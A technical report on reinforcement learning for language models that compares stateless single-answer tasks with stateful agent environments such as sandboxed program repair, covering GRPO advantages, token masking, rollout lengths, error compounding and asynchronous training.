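# Reinforcement Learning for Language Models With and Without a Changing Environment: Credit, Rewards and Sample Efficiency

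## Rollouts without state and environments with state

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it attempt tasks and scoring the results. For a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, training repeats three steps: the model attempts a task several times, a program called a verifier scores each attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The model is called the policy when viewed as a rule that gives a probability to every possible next action. Much of the early work on this kind of training used questions with one checkable answer, especially in mathematics. Developers now also train models as agents, which run commands, edit files and click through websites, and whose actions change what they are working on.

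When a model is given a competition mathematics problem, it writes several thousand tokens of working and ends with a number. A short script compares that number with the known answer and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. If the model makes a mistake partway through, the mistake affects nothing outside the text, and the model can reread and correct it.

In program repair, by contrast, the model's actions change the environment. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) gave a model a bug report from GitHub and a sandbox, an isolated container holding a snapshot of the faulty code. The model could run shell commands, search files, replace a range of lines and submit its patch when ready. The sandbox returned the output of each command. A turn is one response from the model plus the environment's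 reply. After submission, a test suite returned 1 if the patch passed and 0 if it did not. A file deleted at turn 5 is still missing at turn 40, even if nothing in the later text mentions it.

### The two decision processes

The usual formal description of either task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. For the mathematics problem, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the state as the prompt $x$ plus the text so far, and the action as the next token:

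$$s_t=(x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=y_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=(x,\,y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

The only transition is to append the chosen token. This is deterministic, so all the randomness in a rollout comes from the model's sampling. The reward is usually zero until the last token.

The same task can also be described as a single choice. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole response as one action, after which the episode ends. This agrees with the token-by-token description because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The choice between the two descriptions matters only when we want to give different tokens different shares of the credit.

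Program repair needs more symbols. Golubev and colleagues describe it as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state $z_t$ is hidden and the model sees only observations $o_t$:

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad z_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid z_t,a_t),\qquad o_{t+1}\sim O(\cdot\mid z_{t+1}).$$

Here $z_t$ covers the file system, the source code and the running processes. The action $a_t$ is a whole command, with any reasoning before it. The observation is the command's output, including error messages and exit codes. The model chooses each action using only the history $h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$, which starts with the bug report $o_0$ and contains every action and observation so far. Mathematics is the degenerate case in which the environment gives no feedback.

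When an environment has hidden state, the text no longer describes the whole situation. In mathematics, a trainer can cut a rollout at any point, give the model the text up to the cut, and sample new endings. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods, warns that doing the same in a sandbox restores the text but not the environment. The files stay as the old rollout left them unless someone has saved and restored them too.

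State and unpredictability are separate properties, though they often occur together. In *The Training Grounds*, the blogger leehanchung classifies the tools that agents use by both. A Python interpreter gives the same output for the same code but keeps state between calls. A live web search keeps no state but can return different results on different days. A browser keeps state and is also unpredictable.

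### Three kinds of independence

It is common to call rollouts in mathematics independent. That word covers three separate claims, and stateful tasks do not break all of them.

- **Nothing outside the text changes during a rollout.** This is the sense in which a mathematics rollout is stateless, and the one that program repair gives up by its nature.
- **Rollouts start from the same state and do not affect one another.** Two attempts at one problem begin from the same prompt, and neither can interfere with the other.
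- **Nothing persists afterwards.** Once the verifier has given its score, the attempt leaves no trace except through the update to the model.

Usage in the field does not distinguish these properties. leehanchung calls most academic benchmarks stateless because each episode starts fresh. By that definition, a program-repair sandbox is stateless as long as it is reset between episodes. From here on, this report calls such a sandbox stateful, because the model's actions in one turn change what it encounters in the next. Four cases show how the properties can occur separately.

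| Case | Does anything outside the text change during a rollout? | Do rollouts start alike and stay apart? | Does anything persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | No | Yes, at no cost | No |
| Search over a fixed collection | No | Yes, at no cost | No |
| Resettable sandbox | Yes | Yes, if each rollout has its own copy | No, once the copy is gone |
| Live service | Yes, and other users change it too | Not reliably | Yes |

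Search over a fixed collection of documents has no changing state, because no query alters a document and $z$ in the notation above stays constant. It is the case most often mistaken for an environment with state, since it has turns and observations and most of the collection is hidden from the model. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, logged 16,323 turns in 2,048 rollouts of a search agent, about eight turns each. A task can therefore take many turns without having state in the sense used here, and results from search agents may not carry over to agents that edit files.

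In a sandbox, engineers have to build the separation between rollouts. Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that each rollout gets its own clean container because agents edit files and change database entries, so one rollout's errors would disrupt the others in a shared environment. Running these containers takes substantial infrastructure. One team that Wolfe quotes started 512 containers in parallel at every training step and crashed the software that manages them. Containers also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. *SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for software agents, excludes tasks with a failed container from both the reward and the update.

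A live service can't be reset to an earlier state. For example, eight copies of a model can't all try the same purchase in a real shop from the same starting point. Zhang notes that calls time out or hit rate limits, and that pages change between visits. Some simulated workplaces fall between resettable environments and live services because they keep their state on purpose. leehanchung gives the example of EnterpriseOps-Gym, which has 164 database tables and 512 tools, and where actions in one task change the state that later tasks start from.

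The standard training algorithm depends most on the separation of rollouts, of the three properties, because it scores each rollout against others with the same starting point.

### From reward to update

The goal of training is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is a rollout and $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient is

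$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The logarithm splits the probability of a rollout into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau)=\log p(o_0)+\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_t\log P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

$P_{\text{env}}$ is the chance of the next observation given everything so far, with the hidden state averaged out. As Ren and colleagues note, neither the choice of tasks nor the behaviour of the environment depends on $\theta$, so the first and last terms have zero gradient and disappear. What remains is a sum over the tokens that the model wrote:

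$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R(\tau)-b)\sum_t\sum_k\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_{t,k}\mid h_t,a_{t,<k})\Big],$$

with $a_{t,k}$ the $k$-th token of turn $t$. The baseline $b$ is any number that does not depend on the actions in the rollout. Subtracting it leaves the average unchanged, because the inner sum averages to zero, and a good choice makes the estimate less noisy. The difference $R(\tau)-b$ is the advantage: how much better this rollout did than expected.

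The derivation does not depend on what the hidden state was, so the estimate is right on average for both a one-turn answer and a sixty-turn repair. An argument that stateful training needs a different method therefore has to be about how noisy the estimate is, how much time and compute each rollout takes, what the model tries during training, or what the reward measures.

The algorithm that most of this literature starts from is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a critic, a second model that estimates the expected reward, and use it as the baseline. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts of the same task and takes their mean reward instead. In the form given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the advantage of rollout $i$ is

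$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's $G$ rewards.

A widely used variant, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops the division and keeps $A_i=r_i-\bar r$.

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts of one task succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of $+0.75$ and each failure $-0.25$. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.433, turns these into $+1.73$ and $-0.58$. Every token the model wrote in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage. A mathematics rollout is a single answer, but a software repair may take sixty turns. If a successful repair spent ten of those turns reading the wrong file, the tokens in those ten turns get the same positive advantage as the rest. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains software agents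 this way on full-size datasets, with groups of eight and pass-or-fail rewards, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Golubev and colleagues use groups of ten and do divide by it, and they acknowledge that spreading one advantage over thousands of tokens can make updates noisy.

If all eight rollouts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. Both teams discard such groups.

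(The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so strictly it is not independent of it. The damage is only a change of scale. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, shows that multiplying the undivided advantage by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the result of comparing each rollout with the mean of the others. For the group above, $0.75\times 8/7=0.857$, which is $1-1/7$.)

Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation is a secondary dispute, but it changes which tasks contribute most to learning. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, division weights any small improvement on a task by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model solves it. This weight is smallest at $p=0.5$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that the divided formula gives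 the most weight to prompts that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. That is true of a single rollout whose result differs from the rest of its group, but overstated for the group as a whole. In a group of eight split 7 to 1, the sizes of the advantages add up to 1.75 without division, compared with 4 for an even split. With division, the totals are about 5.3 and 8, so the uneven group's relative weight rises but remains below the even group's.

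The extra weight may also be useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dropping the division plays down questions on which only a few attempts succeeded, and those may be the ones worth learning from. In a small trial on school mathematics with a one-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that the undivided variant, which also changes the length normalization, scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard one. The variant's two runs differed from each other by about as much as the variant differed from the standard. The trial was short, at 80 steps, but it gives no reason to expect much from this choice alone.

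The method of averaging over tokens also matters more as rollouts get longer. The original formula averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over rollouts, so a token in a long rollout counts for less than a token in a short one. In mathematics, the objection is that a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token. In software, the concern is that long rollouts count for too little, since Liu and colleagues expect them to contain most of the interesting behaviour. They therefore divide by the total number of tokens in the batch rather than averaging task by task.

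### Why the environment's words do not count

A rollout in a sandbox is stored as one sequence in which the model's commands alternate with the environment's replies. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Mask the Environment* that the replies made up about 45% of the tokens in a collection of 50,000 terminal sessions. Training code uses a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens the model wrote, to compute the loss on only those tokens.

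The mask is needed because, as the derivation above shows, the environment's terms have no gradient with respect to the policy. Without it, the code treats the environment's replies as if the model had chosen them. The update would then make the printed output of the model's commands more likely after a successful rollout and less likely after a failed one, even when that output is accurate. Neither change has anything to do with choosing better commands. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, adds that the unmasked loss would reward memorizing the returned rows. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in the gradient when the environment emits unexpected text.

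Masked tokens stay in the context, so the model still reads every reply before it acts again. The argument covers only the policy-gradient loss. Researchers can still train a model to predict its environment as a separate objective, as Zhang, Makhija and colleagues did before reinforcement learning began, with some benefit afterwards.

### How long rollouts are

The following ranges come from Zhang's survey.

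| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated household and shopping tasks (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Realistic websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |

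A rollout without state can be longer than one with state. Solving a hard competition problem, for example, can take more tokens than a whole shopping episode. Comparisons between "reasoning" and "agent" training usually change several things at once: the number of tokens, the number of turns, whether anything is hidden, and whether actions have lasting effects. The results alone are not enough to identify which of these caused a difference.

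Training runs also tend to stay near the bottom of the software range because they limit turns and tokens. Golubev and colleagues began with 40 turns and 65,000 tokens and later allowed 80 turns and 131,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues stop at 100 turns or 131,072 tokens. These limits are part of the task the model faces. In *SWE-Master*, about 20% of rollouts ran out of turns or tokens and scored zero even when they had made progress. Training eventually collapsed, which *SWE-Master* fixed by submitting unfinished work anyway.

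### The question in dispute

Developers use the same update rule for a single answer and for a hundred-turn repair. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, must change when the environment has state. Some think the algorithm can stay the same as long as the sandboxes are reliable and the verifier is sound. Zhang takes nearly the opposite view. The survey considers whether the credit methods developed for reasoning still work when models interact with real environments, and concludes "largely no". Those who want a change propose different ones. Some would give each turn its own advantage, either by comparing rollouts or by training a critic, and others would make the reward more detailed than pass or fail. Further proposals are to teach the model to predict its environment, and to split long tasks into separate steps so that each is more like a single-answer mathematics problem.

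## One problem posed both ways

Mathematics and program repair differ in more than whether the environment changes, so a cleaner test gives a model the same problem with a changing environment and without one. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with planning problems that a computer can solve exactly, such as how much stock to order each day.

Each problem comes in three forms. In the first, written-out form, the prompt contains the whole problem and the model returns an answer. In the second, the model gets the same numbers at the start but must use tools to act in a simulated environment that changes during the task. The third uses the same environment but hides some of the numbers, so the model must use turns to find them. The same formula scores all three forms, and the model can run Python in each.

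### Environments built from solved problems

Shen and colleagues decide how to score a training environment before writing it. Generators of training environments usually work in the opposite order, so the scoring may not match the environment. In their method, a program draws the parameters of a problem at random, and a conventional solver then computes $u^*$, the best achievable value, and $u_0$, the value a simple default policy obtains. For most of the problems, the default policy uses the rough forecasts that every player sees, splits any shared budget evenly and never gathers better information.

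Only then does a language model write the setting. It takes a passage from a real document and builds a scenario, a database and at least ten tools around the solved problem. For most problem types, a final check replays the solver's solution through those tools and rejects the environment if the result differs from $u^*$. The process yielded 3,300 environments at one to three cents each. An episode that ends with value $u$ earns

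$$r=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{u-u_0}{u^*-u_0}\right),$$

where clipping turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The default policy scores 0, the optimum scores 1, and results in between get partial credit. A score of 0 can therefore mean anything from a harmless default to a ruinous plan. The solver also knows every hidden number, so even a perfect player may fall short of 1 when it has to pay for information.

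In one of these environments, the model runs a hardware warehouse for six days. It stocks servo motors, optical encoders and thermal units. A truck brings at most six units a day, and each trip costs 37.69. Unsold stock carries over at a cost, and missed sales can't be made up later. The model receives a forecast for each product, but the forecasts are unreliable. The motor forecast is 5, 5, 5, 2, 4 and 1, while true demand is 6, 5, 4, 2, 4 and 2. Probing a product reveals its true demand for all six days and uses up a turn.

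The days can't be planned separately. An encoder sells for 12.05 and costs 3.13 to order, so three of them earn less than 27 after ordering costs, and a half-empty truck loses money. Motors earn the least for the space they take up. Customers want 42 encoders and thermal units over the six days, and the truck can carry only 36 units in that time, so a good plan includes few motors. On the first day customers want only five encoders and thermal units, so the sixth place on the truck is best used for a unit to sell on the second day, when they want nine. The solver computes a best total of 45.01 and a default total of 22.74, so a model that finished with 40 would score $(40-22.74)/(45.01-22.74)\approx0.78$.

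### Where the score is lost

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with GRPO on the form with hidden numbers, using three families of problem: inventory, delivery routing and negotiation. The run took 34 updates and 34,816 rollouts. Each rollout earned a single reward, given at the end. In evaluation, the trained model's episodes averaged about 60 turns.

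The table gives scores before and after training for the five families tested in all three forms. The goal in a knapsack problem is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. In linear and quadratic programs, the goal is to find the best quantities under a set of constraints.

| Family | In training? | Written out | Acted out, numbers revealed | Acted out, numbers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
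| Inventory | Yes | 0.976 → 0.999 | 0.469 → 0.968 | 0.449 → 0.912 |
| Routing | Yes | 0.897 → 0.965 | 0.226 → 0.889 | 0.148 → 0.866 |
| Knapsack | No | 0.984 → 0.996 | 0.132 → 0.948 | 0.117 → 0.843 |
| Linear programs | No | 0.978 → 1.000 | 0.161 → 0.732 | 0.143 → 0.661 |
| Quadratic programs | No | 0.975 → 1.000 | 0.168 → 0.836 | 0.162 → 0.795 |
| Average | | 0.962 → 0.992 | 0.231 → 0.875 | 0.204 → 0.815 |

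Before training, the average is 0.758 lower on the hardest form than on the written-out form. Requiring the model to act, with every number still visible, accounts for 0.731 of that drop. Hiding the numbers accounts for the remaining 0.027.

That second figure probably understates how much hidden information matters. In four of the five families, the untrained model scored below 0.23 even with everything revealed, so hiding information could not lower its score much. After training, hiding the numbers accounts for about a third of the total gap (0.060 of 0.177).

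The low scores with the numbers revealed are more surprising. The model has all the data and a Python interpreter, and its actions have predictable effects, so it could work out the entire plan before its first action, as it does when the problem is written out. Transcripts suggest that the untrained model often didn't try to plan ahead. In a seven-period knapsack problem with one shared budget, it inspected all eight items, then wrote "For each period, find best combination". It used 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods and scored 0. The trained model computed a single plan for all seven periods and scored 1.

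Two other pairs of transcripts show how the models gathered information. In one, the untrained model noted that it should inspect the items, looked at four of eight and started buying. It later found that it couldn't afford an item it had already picked out as valuable. In the other, the models paid a fee for each inspection. Both found the best option early, but the untrained model inspected all 14 candidates, paid 134 and scored 0. The trained model stopped after eight, paid 27 and scored 0.799. Shen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each mistake is.

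The acted-out form differs from the written-out form in more than state. It also adds dozens of turns, tools to operate and a much longer context. Shen and colleagues did not test a version with many turns but no lasting consequences, which would have separated these factors. They did check whether training had simply taught the model to use Python more often. Across eight families, more frequent Python use explained 0.030 of an average gain of 0.443.

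Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) also posed the same cases both ways in *From Evidence to Action*, and found a different weakness. Models either judged whether a proposed action, such as a refund, should go ahead, or investigated and acted themselves. Three combinations of model and agent software scored at least 95% as judges but at most 52% as agents. The usual fault was acting too early. Across all ten combinations tested, agents acted before gathering the required evidence in 37% to 67% of the single-action episodes in which they took an action. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

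The scoring explains part of this gap, since a judge only picks one of three verdicts, while an agent has to get every step right. The tasks also differ, because handling a refund takes careful checking but little planning, while running a warehouse takes a plan in which each day depends on the others. Having to act revealed poor planning in the warehouse study and poor checking in the refund study.

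### Larger problems and unfamiliar tasks

If acting over time is the main difficulty, longer problems should be harder. Shen and colleagues tested this by training a separate copy of the model on each of four sizes of knapsack problem.

| Items × periods | Untrained | Trained at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 5 | 0.432 | 0.843 |
| 8 × 7 | 0.321 | 0.872 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.237 | 0.912 |
| 11 × 11 | 0.085 | 0.946 |

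The untrained model does worse on larger problems, though the test can't show whether the extra items or the extra periods cause this. Training works at every size, so a single reward at the end was still enough to learn from at eleven periods. The rise in the trained scores is harder to interpret because each score is relative to the default policy's result on the same problem, and the default may fall further below the optimum as problems grow.

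The original trained model also improved on all eight families it had not seen. The gain was 0.726 on knapsack problems, but only 0.085 on one kind of scheduling and 0.066 on a search task where each inspection costs money. Outside the generated problems, its average on ten tests of tool use rose from 61.25 to 64.08, and its score on 20 travel-planning tasks rose from 0.700 to 0.794.

The largest change came in *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which gives a model ¥100,000 to run up to four simulated online shops for a year, buying stock, bargaining with suppliers and handling returns. Over five runs, the untrained model ended with ¥54,294 on average and went bankrupt once. The trained model averaged ¥182,844 and never went bankrupt, in runs of 1,147 to 1,825 turns. Qwen3.7-Max, another Alibaba model, averaged ¥165,224, but its five runs ranged from about ¥6,000 to ¥359,000,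 so more runs could easily change which of the two ranks higher. The best model that Fan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged ¥1.43 million.

The shop is also fairly close to the training problems. Two of the three training families were inventory and negotiation, and the two papers share eight authors. Still, training on just any stateful environment doesn't seem to be enough. When Shen and colleagues trained the same starting model for the same number of steps on environments from another generator, EnvScaler, it averaged ¥52,661 in the shop, about the same as before training.

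These results come from one base model, one training run and one evaluation seed. Every training problem had a solver, which made exact partial credit possible, but few real tasks offer that. Shen and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came from the graded reward and how much from the interface. The base model's skill at written problems did not carry over to acting, but they trained only on the acted-out form, so the experiment doesn't show whether more training on written problems would have helped.

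### What the model expects to persist

Some of the state in an agent's task belongs to the agent's own workspace, and *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) changes only that part. Its agents write blocks of Python that call tools. A persistent interpreter keeps their variables between turns, while a restarting interpreter clears them. Progress in the task survives either way. The experiment trained copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate transcripts recorded with one interpreter or the other, without reinforcement learning, and then tested each copy with both.

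The main task was to inspect items with hidden properties and choose a valuable set under a weight limit. With up to 80 tool calls per turn, a model trained and tested with the persistent interpreter reached 0.77 of the best possible value. With the restarting interpreter, the same model reached 0.61 and used 4.4 times as many tokens. With up to 25 calls, the scores were 0.66 and 0.07, respectively.

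The collapse came from the model's habit, learned in training, of inspecting items in one long loop. The lower limit cut the loop off partway, the restart erased the results, and the model began again. After its first turn, it made 681 inspections to add 2.1 new items to its record, while the same model with a persistent interpreter added 13.2 items in 89 inspections. Saving the variables after each interruption recovered only 17% of the lost quality, and the model started over as often as before. When it was also told which variables had survived, it started over on 31% of the turns after an interruption instead of 86%, but the final quality did not improve.

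The collapse did not appear in two other tasks, where the limit rarely interrupted anything. The two interpreters also came with different instructions, so persistence was not quite the only difference. Even so, the result gives developers a practical reason to match the training environment to the one where the agent will work, because a model can learn what persists between turns and may not adjust when that changes.

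### Length without state

Models can fail at long tasks even when there is nothing to plan and no environment to change. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

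Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another at turn 100. Long histories reduced accuracy less in larger models, but earlier errors still made new ones more likely. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

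Splitting a fixed amount of work into more turns had no consistent effect. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with an intermediate number of moderately difficult turns. So having more turns does not always hurt performance, and it is a poor explanation for the whole drop that Shen and colleagues found. The models date from 2025, so the exact lengths at which they failed are out of date.

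### Errors over sixty turns

A simple calculation shows why small error rates matter in long tasks. If a model gets each turn right with probability $p$, turns are independent, and one mistake ruins the attempt, then the chance of finishing $t$ turns is $p^t$. Over 60 turns,

$$0.99^{60}\approx0.55,\qquad 0.95^{60}\approx0.05.$$

A model that is right on 99% of turns succeeds a little more than half the time, and one that is right on 95% of turns almost always fails. Sinha and colleagues point out that, by the same formula, small improvements in per-turn accuracy greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If $p$ is the per-turn accuracy, the success rate drops to 50% at $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ turns, which is about 14 turns at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

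Real agents do not make errors independently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software tasks, 3.0% of steps that follow a correct step are wrong, against 40.4% of steps that follow a wrong one. Errors that cluster like this do more damage once they begin, but they also leave more runs untouched. At those rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If such errors were independent, 5% of 60-step runs would contain none. With clustering, a run that starts well has a 16% chance of containing none. (Hard tasks may account for some of the clustering, since they produce many errors in a row whatever the agent does.)

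Recovery changes the result much more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In its illustrative version, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never repairs anything, 16% of runs are still clean after 60 steps. If it makes new mistakes at the same rate but has a 50% chance of repairing the damage at each step, about 80% are clean.

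Weaker models fall well short of that. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B eventually recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps in multi-turn tool tasks and corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that had any.

The calculation $p^t$ is therefore most accurate when mistakes are permanent. A model that reads the wrong file during a software repair wastes a turn but can still succeed. It can also recover from deleting a file if it notices and has a copy. In the warehouse, a missed sale can't be undone, but the reward is graded, so the missed sale only lowers the score. Two tasks with the same number of turns and the same error rate can have very different success rates, depending on which mistakes the model can undo.

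## The view that rewarding the outcome of whole episodes is enough

The simplest position is that the algorithm needs no change. To train an agent, a developer takes the method that worked for mathematics, replaces the question with a sandbox and the answer key with a test suite, and still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Any further effort goes into more environments and more compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a book-length overview, describes GRPO over complete trajectories as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". The warehouse and routing agents that Shen and colleagues trained also learned from a single reward at the end of each episode.

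### The case for whole-episode credit

A final check measures something close to what the user wants, such as whether the tests pass. Rewarding an intermediate step relies on a guess about which steps help, and a wrong guess trains the model to take steps that don't. The final reward also gives a gradient estimate that is right on average, as derived earlier.

When a repair succeeds after ten wasted turns, those turns get positive credit too. Supporters of this view reply that other rollouts correct the mistake. If all eight rollouts in the earlier group with two successes begin by reading the same wrong file, the advantages on that action sum to $2\times0.75-6\times0.25=0$, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. If, over many rollouts, 25% succeed overall but only 20% of those that read the file do, the average advantage on reading it is about $-0.05$, and training slowly discourages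 it.

Learning is slow because individual results among those rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.4. It takes about 64 of them for the average signal to be as large as its standard error ($0.4/\sqrt{64}=0.05$). Equal credit therefore needs many rollouts to identify the useful turns, which is why this approach requires a lot of compute.

The recipe also avoids a critic's errors. A critic has to predict from a half-finished transcript whether the repair will succeed, and its errors go into the updates. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) favour a critic in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, but to get a good one they pretrained it on a large amount of data, updated it twice for every policy update, and froze some of its layers to keep its training stable.

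Finally, rewarding outcomes is easy to extend to new tasks, because any task with a resettable environment and a final check can be added to the training set, and nobody has to decide what counts as progress halfway through. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for coding agents, argues that the main obstacle to building such agents is training infrastructure rather than model size. But it also lists sparse rewards and coarse credit assignment among the difficulties of long-horizon training.

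### One training step

A batch might contain 16 repair tasks with eight rollouts each, the batch size Hou and colleagues use for GRPO. The training system starts 128 sandboxes, eight identical copies per task, and the model works through its turns in each one. The inference engine, the software that generates the model's text, records the probability of every token. Because the model samples tokens at random, the eight copies of a task soon differ. By turn 6, one may have an edited file while another is unchanged.

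When the model submits its work or reaches the turn limit, the verifier runs the tests in that rollout's own sandbox. This is the first point at which any reward exists. The system computes the group advantages, copies them onto the model's tokens and masks the environment's replies. The update then increases

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid\cdot)}.$$

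Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for the model's own tokens and 0 for the environment's, $M$ is the number of the model's tokens in the batch, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a critic. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token from a successful rollout stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token from a failed one stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

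The system sends the new parameters to the inference engine, deletes the sandboxes and starts the next batch. Every part of the step would work the same way for a mathematics problem. Long episodes cause trouble in practice because they produce more useless groups, vary widely in how long they take, and exceed the model's context window.

### Groups that teach nothing

On hard tasks, the rollouts in a group often all earn the same reward. If the model solves a task 25% of the time, this happens in about 10% of groups of eight. The share rises to 66% if the model solves the task 5% of the time, and to 92% at 1%. Discarding such a group can waste hundreds of turns in software repair, but only eight short answers in school mathematics.

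Developers therefore choose tasks by difficulty. For mathematics and science, *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes keeping problems that the model's predecessor rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model behind the coding tool Cursor, describes giving harder tasks more weight later in training, judging difficulty by the number of turns and thinking tokens in past rollouts.

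### Stale policies

If one repair takes five minutes and another takes an hour, a system that waits for the whole batch leaves most of its processors idle. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by updating the model as rollouts arrive. The model therefore changes, perhaps several times, before a long rollout finishes, so part of the rollout comes from an older policy. The ratio $\rho$ corrects for small changes in the policy but becomes unreliable for large ones.

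Hou and colleagues argue that groups make the problem worse. GRPO can't compute any advantage until the slowest of the eight rollouts has finished, so the other seven get older while they wait. Their method, SAO, runs one rollout per task, trains on it as soon as it finishes, and uses a critic as the baseline. It also discards every token whose probability has moved outside a set range in either direction, whereas ordinary clipping removes such a token only when the update would push its probability further in the same direction.

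They tested the two changes separately, starting from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that the model attempted with a Python tool, plain GRPO rose from 80.4% to 84.2% and then collapsed after about 160 steps. GRPO with the stricter clipping stayed stable and reached 93.5%, and SAO reached 97.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from handling stale tokens, which needs no change in how credit is assigned. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 repair tasks, the starting model scored 23.0%, GRPO with the stricter clipping 27.0% and SAO 29.8%. The difference between SAO and GRPO with the stricter clipping is 14 tasks, and Hou and colleagues do not report how much it varies between training runs.

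Training without group comparisons seems to require a good critic. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of each task's last eight rewards, AIME accuracy was 79.8%, no better than before training. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that SAO's pretrained critic is not public and reports results for a lighter version without it. GRPO beat this version on single-turn reasoning but did worse on multi-turn agent tasks. *Li²SAO* therefore uses group comparisons until the critic has learned enough, then switches to single rollouts.

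Cursor kept comparing rollouts in groups and reduced staleness instead. Its inference engine loads new parameters in the middle of a rollout, so the later turns come from a more recent model. This shows that group comparison can work in a highly asynchronous system, though Cursor doesn't report how it performs against single rollouts.

### Episodes longer than the context

A long repair can exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. One solution is for the model to summarize its progress and continue from the summary. This adds a risk in a stateful environment, because the sandbox keeps every change, including any the summary omits.

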